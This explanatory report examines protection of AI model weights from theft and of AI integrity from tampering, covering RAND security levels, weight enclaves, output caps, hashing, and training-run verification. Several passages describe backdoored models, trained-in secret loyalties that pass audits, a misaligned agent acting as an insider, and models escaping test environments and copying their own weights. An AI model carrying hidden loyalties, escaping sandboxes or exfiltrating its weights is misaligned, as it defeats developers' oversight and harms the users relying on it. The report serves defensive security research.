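# Securing model weights and protecting AI integrity: how the two problems relate

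## What are model weights, and what does it mean to protect an AI system's integrity?

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns during training. They determine how the model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output. The large language models behind chatbots and coding assistants have hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, stored in files that can reach terabytes. An AI developer has reason to guard these files against theft, because anyone who copies them can run the model for any purpose, outside the developer's control. The developer also has reason to guard against tampering, because someone who secretly changes the files, or the material that produces them, can alter how the model behaves for everyone who relies on it. Security specialists treat theft as a failure of confidentiality and tampering as a failure of integrity.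 Most of the published work since 2024 has dealt with theft.

### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each weight sets the strength of one connection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that these values come from training and are not written by hand. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance, repeating this over an enormous number of examples.

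In an ordinary program, developers write the instructions, and security tools can flag a line that someone has altered. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity*, a report from the think tank IAPS, that a behaviour learned from bad data leaves no such obvious trace. It is stored somewhere in the weights, along with everything else the model has learned.

Developers start by gathering text from across the internet and buying more from commercial suppliers, so much of the training data comes from places they do not control. They pass it all through data filters, which are programs or models that remove duplicates, harmful content and other unwanted material.

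In pre-training, the developer feeds the filtered data to the network. The training code, the software that runs this process, spreads the work over tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Along the way, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and records how well the model performed at each one. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

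Post-training then refines the model. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a scoring process rewards the good ones, based on human preferences or an automatic check, such as whether code works. Developers alternate between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications. Most post-training data comes from private sources, and a growing share is synthetic, often written by another model.

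Finally, the developer copies the approved weights to the servers that answer users and adds other software, such as a chat interface, content filters, and tools like web search. The developer also writes system instructions, which the model receives along with the user's request and which steer its answers. Anyone who edits these instructions changes what users get, even though the instructions are not part of the weights. After release, developers continue to fine-tune the model and replace the deployed version.

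Algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to train, are a further asset with no fixed place in this sequence. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US research organisation RAND, cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A valuable insight may be only a few lines of pseudocode, and it can exist in code, internal documents and a researcher's memory at the same time.

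### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

NIST, the US standards agency, defines information security by the goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who are not allowed to have it, so stealing a model's weights breaks it. Integrity means keeping information and systems free from unauthorised change, so planting hidden behaviour in a model breaks it. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry that takes its wording from NIST, also includes authenticity in integrity, so a convincing fake counts as an integrity failure too. Availability means that a system works when people need it. An attacker can break it by flooding an AI data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

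Companies have a commercial reason to maintain availability, because they lose revenue and customers during outages. Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge that companies have a similar reason to prevent integrity failures, which could damage their reputations. But they argue that industry and government still give the problem too little attention, and that nobody has yet produced a framework for it like RAND's framework for theft.

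They define AI integrity as the absence of "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's outputs or behaviour. Under this definition, even an authorized change can violate integrity if it is secret. For example, a chief executive with the authority to order changes to a model could secretly have it favour the executive's own interests, which would compromise its integrity without breaking any access rule. A political slant that the developer openly announced would not be an integrity violation, but a matter for customers, critics and regulators.

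### Copying and changing

To steal model weights, a thief has to read them and get a copy out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) argued that the size of the files makes theft easier to monitor or prevent. Most legitimate uses of the weights do not require free access to the whole file, so a developer can route access through an interface that resists copying.

A tamperer only needs to write something, either to the weights themselves or to one of the things that shape them. The second route may not even require a break-in, because anyone can publish a web page that a developer later collects as training data. Tampering can also involve far less data than theft. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted hidden behaviour in models using 250 documents. By their arithmetic, that is about 287,000 tokens (word fragments), which is roughly a megabyte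 of text, while a thief would have to copy out terabytes.

Each asset in the pipeline has its own version of both problems.

| Asset | What copying it gives an attacker | What changing it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | A working model, free of the developer's monitoring | Put a compromised model in place of the approved one (a model swap) |
| Training data | Part of what it takes to train a similar model | Teach the model something the attacker chose (data poisoning) |
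| Data filters | Knowledge of which poisoned material will get through | Let poisoned material through |
| Training code | The techniques written into it | Slow or spoil training with bugs |
| Algorithmic insights | A way to build better models, over several generations | Little directly, since the idea exists in many copies |
| System instructions | A view of how the developer steers the model | Steer it elsewhere, or supply a phrase that switches on hidden behaviour |

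The table is coarse. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) examines generative AI systems part by part, from training data to deployment interfaces, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability, most of which differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws.

Stealing a model's weights can also help an attacker tamper with the model. The attacker can take their time training a compromised version from the stolen copy, but they still need write access to put it on the developer's servers.

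### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on integrity by their purpose. Sabotage is meant to make a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run, while subversion is meant to make it serve someone else.

States have sabotaged each other's technology before. Banerjee, in a separate essay, cites Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked Iranian centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and the CIA's Operation Merlin, which fed Iran flawed designs for nuclear weapons. A developer has a decent chance of noticing a sabotaged AI model, because its benchmark scores should fall. But Banerjee allows that some damage might show up only in real work, and that even when scores visibly drop, the developer may have little idea why.

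Subversion comes in three grades. The mildest is systematic bias, such as favouring one government's view of the world whenever politics comes up. Because the slant appears consistently, evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking about sensitive topics. Removing it is harder, because the slant is difficult to trace to particular documents among trillions of tokens and people disagree about what a neutral answer would be.

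A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that writes sound software until it recognises a US government codebase, then inserts subtle vulnerabilities. Ordinary testing may never hit the trigger. Banerjee's essay describes the trade-off an attacker faces in choosing a trigger. One as broad as "any American codebase" would fire so often that testers would plausibly catch it before release. An obscure string of characters is much easier to hide, but the backdoor then affects only the places where that string occurs. An attacker who has already broken into a few important codebases could plant the string there, so a narrow trigger is more suited to attacking chosen targets than to causing mass damage.

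The most serious grade is a secret loyalty, a model's hidden disposition to advance one party's interests across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about a form that needs no trigger, in which the model works out for itself what would help its principal, the person or state it serves. They judged that current models lacked the awareness and agency for this but might acquire both in the near future.

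Cruder versions already exist. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that researchers can train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and that these loyalties escape audits that look only at inputs and outputs. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, describes how Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models to favour a principal under specific conditions. With realistic levels of access, auditors could not tell these models from normal ones. Asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty, even when the auditors knew its general form. It is not yet known whether current methods can also produce the broad kind of loyalty, in which the model chooses when and how to act.

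The boundaries between the grades are not sharp. A loyalty that acts only under narrow conditions is close to a backdoor with a named beneficiary, and Banerjee and Aarne say that the attacker may use the same method for both, with the difference being how capable the model is. A model's behaviour alone may not show whether there was an attacker. In July 2025 observers found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of who had made it.

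### Hashes, signatures and provenance

Three tools from ordinary computing help a developer show that a file is the right one.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if any bit of the file changes. A developer can record the hash of the approved weights, recompute it later on the servers that answer users, and compare the two. If they differ, the file has changed.

A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a given key approved a file and that the file has not changed since. Computers check signatures on software updates to confirm that they came from the company the user trusts. A hash alone does not provide this assurance, because an attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash.

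Provenance is a record of where a model or dataset came from and what people did to it. For a model, Banerjee means signed records of how the developer trained it and on what data, with verified hashes at each stage. IC3's *AI Data Security*, joint guidance from US and allied security agencies, recommends digital signatures and provenance tracking for data used in AI systems.

Hashes and signatures can show that a file is the one somebody approved, but not whether it should have been approved. If poisoned data gives a model a backdoor before the developer hashes and signs it, the model will still pass every hash and signature check. Provenance records can cover earlier stages of the model's development, but they help only if they go back far enough and someone examines them.

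### Who might attack

Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers of AI integrity. States have money, skilled teams and strategic motives, and mainly the risk of exposure and retaliation deters them. Insiders come next, from an engineer recruited by a foreign service to an executive who can override security controls. They already have access that outsiders would need to gain. Terrorist groups might also try, probably by crudely poisoning public datasets.

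Criminals are more of a concern for theft than for tampering. They can expect to make more money by stealing weights or holding data to ransom than by corrupting a model, which takes a lot of skill and may not pay off. An attacker might bias a model that investment firms consult and trade ahead of its advice, but Banerjee and Aarne think simpler financial crimes would pay better.

The remaining candidate is a misaligned AI agent, one with goals its developer did not intend. Developers already use models to write code and aim to have them automate AI research, so such an agent would be an insider in security terms. It could help train its own successor and might pass its goals on.

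### Which problem comes first?

Weight theft had a security framework before integrity did. RAND's 2024 report covered only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and set out five Security Levels for protecting them. It described integrity as important but left it out of scope. Sella Nevo, the lead author, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the team had chosen to focus on theft to "at least start there".

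Later work partly supports the idea that securing weights was also the natural foundation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to protect its algorithmic insights must first secure its weights adequately, then add further measures, though they too are concerned with theft. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends keeping weights on secure servers because this lowers the risk of both theft and tampering.

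Banerjee's essay, by contrast, argues that even perfect protection against exfiltration, the copying of data out of a protected system, would leave a developer unsure whether someone had tampered with the model or its training data. A poisoned web page, for example, enters the training data because the developer chose to collect it. The historical order is clear enough, but it settles little about what a developer should do now, and it leaves open in what sense, if any, securing the weights comes first.

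## How are weights kept from being stolen, and why did that problem get attention first?

RAND gave two reasons for starting with the weights. The first is that the weights hold the result of nearly everything that makes a leading model expensive to build. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A rival reproducing such a model would need similar computing power, the data and the algorithmic improvements, while a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its network, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

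The second, practical reason is that weights are easier to protect than a model's architecture or training data. Many people need to know the architecture to do their jobs, and an engineer can leave with it memorized. Much of the training data is public or for sale. The weights are a large file, which is harder to take out.

RAND's work did not cover integrity, so it left data poisoning off its list of attacks because poisoning is less likely to help anyone steal weights. Work on theft was also in demand. AI companies had begun to publish policies that promised stronger security for more dangerous models, but the policies did not yet set out concrete measures. RAND offered a scale that companies and governments could share. Neither reason implies that theft does more harm than tampering.

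### RAND's five Security Levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies and the rest mainly from government and the security industry. With their help it listed 38 ways to get at a model's weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system altogether
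- attacks specific to AI
- gaining unexpected access to data or networks, including isolated ones
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

Most of these attack methods are familiar from other industries, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them somewhere. Some are cheap; a $180 USB cable, for example, can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

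RAND then sorted attackers into five classes by capacity and asked the experts how feasible each method was for each class. It placed each defence at the lowest level of the scale where attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks. Eight of the 38 methods are probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for states, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook them.

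| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for the weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic encryption and a log of who opened the files |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | Storage on servers only, with managed encryption keys |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Interfaces that resist copying, and two independent layers of defence |
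| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware caps on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation or specialised hardware, eight layers |

Each level includes everything below it. RAND says that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers its level is meant to stop, but only that someone could plausibly claim this of a system at SL5.

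The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but much less about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND's feasibility scores fall roughly in the middle of these opinions, so the upper levels are based more on judgement than on data.

### Fewer copies and narrower access

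A developer has to guard every copy of its weights, including any it has forgotten. Training leaves checkpoints behind, and researchers make temporary copies that they never delete. RAND cites a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held copies of personal records on 17.5 million people. At SL2, a developer keeps weights off laptops and either blocks stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, it keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and anyone who wants another full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

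RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. One of the experts' sharper disagreements was over how many people should have any authorised access. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or unworkable.

Interfaces that resist copying would ease this dispute, and RAND describes three designs. In the first, staff can call only functions that the security team has vetted. For ordinary use, they send in text and get text back. For fine-tuning, a researcher can send inputs through the network and send error signals back, without reading the numbers in between. The vetting has to be strict, because a thief can copy the whole model by repeatedly calling a function that returns a single weight. A function that lets researchers choose their own measure of error can leak the weights too.

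The second design lets researchers run any code on a secure server but limits how much data can come out. RAND's illustrative figures for this limit are not very consistent. RAND suggests capping total output at 1 percent of the weights' size per year, and also giving each researcher a gigabyte a month. For a one-terabyte model, 1 percent is 10 gigabytes, which a single researcher would use up in ten months. Fifty researchers, RAND's example number, could take out 50 gigabytes every month. A developer would have to set the overall limit first and then divide it among researchers.

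In the third design, engineers work freely with the weights in a room with no network connection, and nobody may carry a storage device in or out. This suits the most open-ended research, but it costs more and is hard to scale. RAND warned that much existing practice fits none of the three designs, because popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings are built for full access to the weights.

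### Weight enclaves

The most detailed plan for the top of the scale is *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 that includes security engineers from leading AI companies. The first draft, published in March, assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It covers only what a company must start years ahead, such as buildings and chips. A development copy of the standard's website (SL5 Task Force, 2026) lists a June update, still numbered version 0.1.

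The design has two nested zones. The outer zone is a network with no connection to the outside world, where staff do research and development. The inner zone consists of weight enclaves, which hold the protected models and every system that needs direct access to them for training, fine-tuning, answering queries or studying their internals. Each enclave is in a single building.

Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed can run in an enclave, and nobody can write and run code there interactively. Researchers and AI models run their experiments in confined environments in the outer zone. The draft also includes staff vetting, two-person approval for critical operations and screening of incoming data.

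Isolation is hard to maintain. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks meant to be cut off from the internet had about 300 unintended communications a year. The security company ESET counted 17 malware families over 15 years that used USB devices to reach isolated networks. The enclave's designers therefore assume that an intruder may get in, and they try to ensure that very little data can leave.

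### Capping what can leave

An outbound bandwidth cap limits how fast data can leave the enclave. At SL4 and above, the limit is physical, such as a cable that cannot carry data any faster, so an attacker who controls all the software cannot raise it.

Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and can leave only through a link capped at 1 megabit per second. Sending all 16 trillion bits would take 16 million seconds, or about 185 days. During that time the developer has a chance to notice the theft, and the model may go out of date.

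The example assumes that the thief needs the whole file, cannot usefully compress it and has only one way to get it out. Each of these assumptions can be wrong. RAND notes that models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight. A 4-bit copy is a quarter the size of a 16-bit original. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", so a thief might get dangerous capabilities from a fraction of the weights.

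| What the thief sends at 1 megabit per second per exit | Time needed |
| --- | --- |
| The full 2 terabytes, through one exit | 185 days |
| The full 2 terabytes, through four exits | 46 days |
| A 4-bit copy (500 gigabytes), through one exit | 46 days |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy (125 gigabytes), through one exit | 12 days |

RAND therefore advises developers to assume the useful size of the weights is at most a tenth of the file size. The cap also does not stop a thief from walking out with a disk, so developers also need guards and searches.

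A cap of 1 megabit per second is loose by RAND's standards. It would let out nearly 4 terabytes in a year, twice the size of the model. RAND's example limit for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights' size per year across all connections. For this model, that is about 25 kilobits per second, and stealing all the weights at that rate would take 20 years.

A cap on outgoing data also limits legitimate answers, which have to leave by the same route. If a token is about four characters and a user receives 50 tokens a second, the 1-megabit link can serve roughly 600 people at once with uncompressed text, and the 25-kilobit link about 16. This helps explain why RAND's experts argued so heatedly about caps. Some called them an incredibly useful tool that need not interfere with legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and severely harmful to it.

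Both views can be right about different uses. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their cap works only if the model is much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary, and they have not yet set a figure for the cap. Their main use case is a company whose models do AI research internally. Such a company can reduce the output that leaves the enclave by sending only a model's conclusions, without its intermediate reasoning, or by sending a plan for an experiment and letting weaker models outside carry it out.

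The protected network has no outside connections, so a model kept there can't serve the public. A company that also sold access to the model would have to keep copies somewhere less secure, and a thief would target those.

Caps also constrain training. Developers increasingly want to train across several sites, but separate enclaves are not allowed to connect directly over a network, and any data above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may make multi-site training infeasible. They suggest delivering updates between sites once a day on physical media, but call the idea speculative.

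### Encryption and confidential computing

Encryption protects weights well on a disk or in transit, because a stolen file is useless without the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and an attacker who controls the machine at that point may be able to read them from memory. In January 2024 researchers disclosed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let a malicious program on the same computer read private data from the graphics processor's memory, potentially including model weights.

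Confidential computing aims to close this gap. The chip decrypts and processes the data inside a trusted execution environment, an area that the rest of the machine cannot read. In RAND's version, the environment generates the decryption key and never releases it. It runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and that code can output nothing except the model's answer. The chip can also provide an attestation, which lets a remote system check what the chip is running before sending it anything sensitive.

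RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, though they agreed on little else above SL2. But in mid-2024 the technology was not ready for production on AI chips.

The protection built into AI chips had improved by March 2026, but Thiergart and colleagues still found important gaps. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checking depend on a trusted environment in the computer's central processor. The AI chip does not control them itself, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protections could undermine the AI chip's too. Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist. This is a serious gap if the attacker might be a state with an agent in the data centre, because data must be unencrypted in the chip's cores during a calculation.

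A subtler threat is the composition attack, in which an attacker who controls the order of a chip's operations can combine them to leak data, even if each one is harmless and properly signed. One possible fix is for the chip's firmware to check that operations run in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that these cannot leak data, alone or together. A developer could do this without waiting for chip makers, but the engineering would be more complicated.

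RAND's most ambitious proposal was a sealed device modelled on the hardware security modules that guard the most valuable encryption keys. It would hold the weights, answer queries and allow limited fine-tuning without letting anyone extract them. RAND knew of no such device. Chip makers take years to design new security features, and the SL5 Task Force lists the availability of suitable chips as an open question.

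### Leaks, break-ins and the levels developers meet

The best-known leaks of model weights are fairly old. Meta's LLaMA leaked online in March 2023, and in January 2024 the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed the leak of a model that came close to GPT-4 in performance. RAND counted at least one of these, and arguably both, as the irreversible leak of one of the most capable models of its time. Guarding a particular copy has no value once the model is public.

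The better-documented incidents of 2026 were of other kinds. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group had been using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a worker at a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and used details from a data breach at the startup Mercor to find the model. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the contractor's environment. As reported, the group could use the model but did not take its weights. Still, the weak point was a supplier, and RAND's SL3 requires suppliers with access to sensitive material to match the developer's own security.

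In July, OpenAI's models exploited security flaws, broke out of their test environments and breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outbound cap might be useful even without a human spy, because a model that can break out of one environment might try to copy its own weights out of another. The SL5 draft lists this kind of self-copying among the threats it addresses.

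No theft of model weights by a state has been publicly confirmed, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND's national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state operations they knew of were never disclosed by victims or governments, and most such intrusions go undetected for years.

There is little public evidence of which security levels developers meet. In the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo judged that no existing facility could both make full use of leading AI systems and defend them against the most capable states. He noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 would be too weak against crime syndicates or insiders, though the company's actual security may have been better or worse than planned.

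SL5 remains a goal. The task force wants companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029, and then to be able to put it in place within six months. In August 2026 the US standards agency NIST released a draft analysis of threats and security gaps in AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley described in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### Copying a model through its public interface

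A rival can get much of a model's value without access to its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model many queries, collects the answers and trains a new model to imitate them. Even a perfect enclave would not prevent this if the developer offers the model to the public, because the rival uses the same answers that customers receive.

RAND distinguishes this from model extraction, in which an attacker works out the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers with ordinary customer access have used extraction to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the matrix that converts between tokens and the model's internal numbers. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a full model, with views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible".

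An attacker distilling a model can learn much more from its reasoning trace, the step-by-step working it produces before it answers, than from the final answer alone, so a developer has reason to keep the trace hidden. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reported in October that researchers at Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations so that a model can continue them. The flaw let them move reasoning traces between models, which could make it cheaper to distil a rival. The researchers' demonstration does not establish that anyone has built a competing model this way.

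Developers can make distillation slower and easier to spot. RAND recommends limiting how fast each account can send queries and looking for suspicious patterns across all accounts, since an attacker may spread queries over many fake ones. At SL4, it also recommends adding small random changes to the outputs. But large legitimate customers also send many varied queries, and degrading the outputs for an imitator may degrade them for everyone else. RAND rated these AI-specific measures as less reliable than most of its other recommendations.

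## How can weights be altered or replaced, and how would the developer know?

Limiting what can leave a developer's servers does little to stop someone from altering or replacing the weights on them. Whether the developer notices depends on the kind of change and on having a trustworthy reference to compare the weights with.

### Crude damage and targeted edits

The simplest attack is to break the model by setting some of its weights to zero or adding random noise to them. Banerjee and Aarne rank direct edits like these below data poisoning as a threat because they think the edits are fairly easy to detect. Zeroed weights are visible in the file. Noise raises the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. Developers already record the loss when they save a checkpoint, so a sudden jump stands out. Banerjee adds that developers may be moving too fast to check.

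This argument works for zeroed and noisy weights, but not for every direct edit, because loss is averaged over a lot of text. An attacker could insert a backdoor whose trigger occurs in one test document in a million. Even if the edit raised the loss on that document by 5, the average would rise by only 0.000005, too little to see on a loss curve. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, concede that their checks miss small changes to the weights, which an attacker could use to insert a backdoor.

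Scanning the weights for unusual values may not reveal tampering. *SBFA* (2025) reports that changing a single bit of one weight can reduce a leading language model to near-random guessing on benchmarks, while the altered weight stays within the normal range for its layer. Ordinary testing would catch that drop in performance immediately, but *TFL* (2026) describes a stealthier attack, SilentStriker, which makes a model give wrong answers in fluent, natural language.

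A hash is a much better test than the loss curve, because any edit to a finished file changes its hash. Direct edits to a finished model are therefore easy to detect if the developer has a reliable hash of the approved version and checks the file against it.

### Swaps and adapters

Banerjee and Aarne worry more about model swaps than about direct edits to the weights. Banerjee points out that a swap bypasses every protection on the training data. The training records are still genuine, but they describe a model that is no longer in use. If the attacker started from a stolen copy of the real weights, the replacement could score about the same as the original on almost every test.

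An attacker could also leave the approved file alone and add an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the server combines with the original ones. Developers use adapters legitimately, as a cheap way to fine-tune. In the common method, LoRA, the original matrix of weights W₀ stays fixed and the server calculates with

W = W₀ + (α/r) × B × A

where A and B are two thin matrices, r is the dimension they share, and α sets how strongly they count. If W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. With r = 8, A and B have 65,536 between them, or 0.4 percent as many. A hash of the original file would still match, so the developer has to check everything the server loads.

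### Bits flipped in memory

Weights can also change while a model is running, even if nobody writes to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from neighboring rows and flips bits there. Researchers have known about this in ordinary computer memory for over a decade.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory, work on a separate graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. They produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card, and tried four of them on five image-recognition models. Two had almost no effect, but the other two hit the top bit of a weight's exponent. In the 16-bit format the models used, changing that bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536,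 so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,300. One such flip cut the best model's accuracy from 80 percent to under 0.1 percent. The attackers could not choose which weight to hit, so they moved the model to a random place in memory between attempts. Eight attempts were enough to destroy more than 99 percent of the models' accuracy on average.

The attacker had to run a program on the same card as the victim, with the card's error correction switched off. Turning error correction on stopped the attack but slowed AI workloads by 3 to 10 percent. The team found no bit flips on the A100, a data-centre chip with a different type of memory.

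Error correction no longer looks sufficient on workstation cards. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) reports between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four models of card, compared with 16 in the earlier work. With so many flips, some land in the same protected block of memory, where error correction can repair one flip and detect two but can miss three. With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour, and the paper shows that an attacker could also gain control of the machine. The attacker could then presumably replace the whole model.

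This is probably still a minor threat to a leading developer's largest models, which run on data-centre chips that the developer doesn't have to share with strangers. The threat is greater for anyone running a smaller model on a rented, shared card.

| Tampering | Do test scores fall? | Does the hash of the approved file change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zeroed or noisy weights | Yes, if there is much damage | Yes |
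| Targeted edit | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Model swap | Not necessarily | Yes |
| Added adapter | Not necessarily | No |
| Bits flipped in memory | Often | No |

### Checking the weights that serve users

Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodically comparing the model in use with a reference hash. A full version of the check would go like this:

1. When staff approve a checkpoint for release, a program hashes every file the server will load, including any adapters and the system instructions.
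2. The developer signs these reference hashes and stores them where nobody who can write to the model files can change them.
3. Each server hashes its own copy before loading it, and refuses to start if anything differs.
4. The server repeats the check at intervals. To catch flipped bits, it has to hash the weights in the chip's memory, since the file on disk is still correct.
5. Hardware enforces the check. An attacker who controls the server's software could make it report the right hash while running different weights, so the report should come from a part of the chip that this software cannot alter.

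The last step relies on the same attestation features that developers want for protecting weights from theft, and it inherits their gaps.

Hashing a 2-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second would take about 17 minutes. To save time, servers can hash pieces of the file in parallel and then hash the list of results. Repeating this in layers gives a Merkle tree, which has one hash at the top for the whole model and lets the developer trace a mismatch to a particular piece. Developers often convert weights to a lower precision before serving them, which changes the hash, so someone has to check the conversion and approve the converted file as well.

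A match shows that the server has the approved file, though that file could still contain a backdoor from training. Without the hardware step, a match does not show that this file produced the answers users received, because the server could store the approved model and send queries to a different one.

An auditor could test for that by rerunning a sample of past queries on a trusted copy and comparing the results. Comparing the probabilities the model calculated for each word would work best, because a backdoored model may give exactly the same text as the original when its trigger is absent. Until recently this was impractical, since the same model can give slightly different results each time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes how the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of this variation to the number of queries a server processes together. The company's fix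 gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of an 8-billion-weight model but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5 percent. Another team soon cut that loss to about 34 percent. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a partial solution for different chips, with identical results from a model's linear layers on three generations of NVIDIA hardware.

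### Why training is harder to check

During training the weights change at every step, so there is no approved hash to compare them with. A developer can hash each checkpoint when it is saved, which makes later changes to that checkpoint detectable. But if an intruder changed the weights just before the save, the hash will match the altered version.

Finding out what the weights should have been requires repeating the training computation. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that developers save their training code, the sequence of data batches and periodic snapshots of the weights, and hash them for later checking. An auditor could then load one snapshot, repeat the training up to the next, and compare the results. The purpose was to verify that companies follow rules on large training runs, and most later research has also treated the whole company as the suspect.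 A developer can use the same method to look for tampering by its own staff or by an intruder, and it already has the data and chips to do so.

An auditor needs more than the old weights to repeat a training step exactly. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) also saves the optimiser's running averages (which affect the size of each update), the position in the data and the learning-rate schedule, and the state of the random number generator. Training uses random numbers to set the starting weights and shuffle the data, among other things. A generator started from the same number, called a seed, produces the same sequence, so the auditor can repeat those choices.

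Two chips can give different answers even when they do the same calculation. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, it rounds back to 1.00 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008 and then 1.01. A GPU splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) found that training on three types of GPU gave different models even with the same seed and software.

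### Forged training records

Early methods tolerated small differences between the original training run and a rerun. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), a trainer logs checkpoints as evidence that they trained the model. The verifier reruns some segments and accepts them if the new weights are close enough to the logged ones. To save computing power, the verifier checks only the largest updates, on the theory that a forger would need large updates.

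In *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) soon reported that they could forge a valid record with much less computation than training requires. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) could not get one of these attacks to work and found that the verifier could block another by checking shorter segments. But they then built attacks that needed less computation and worked more widely. A forger can keep false updates within the error that the verifier allows for hardware noise, and can also influence which updates the verifier will pick. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

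These forgers wanted credit for a model they had not trained. Someone who inserts a backdoor into a genuine training run has less to fake, because nearly all of the record is true and only a small deviation has to fit within the tolerance.

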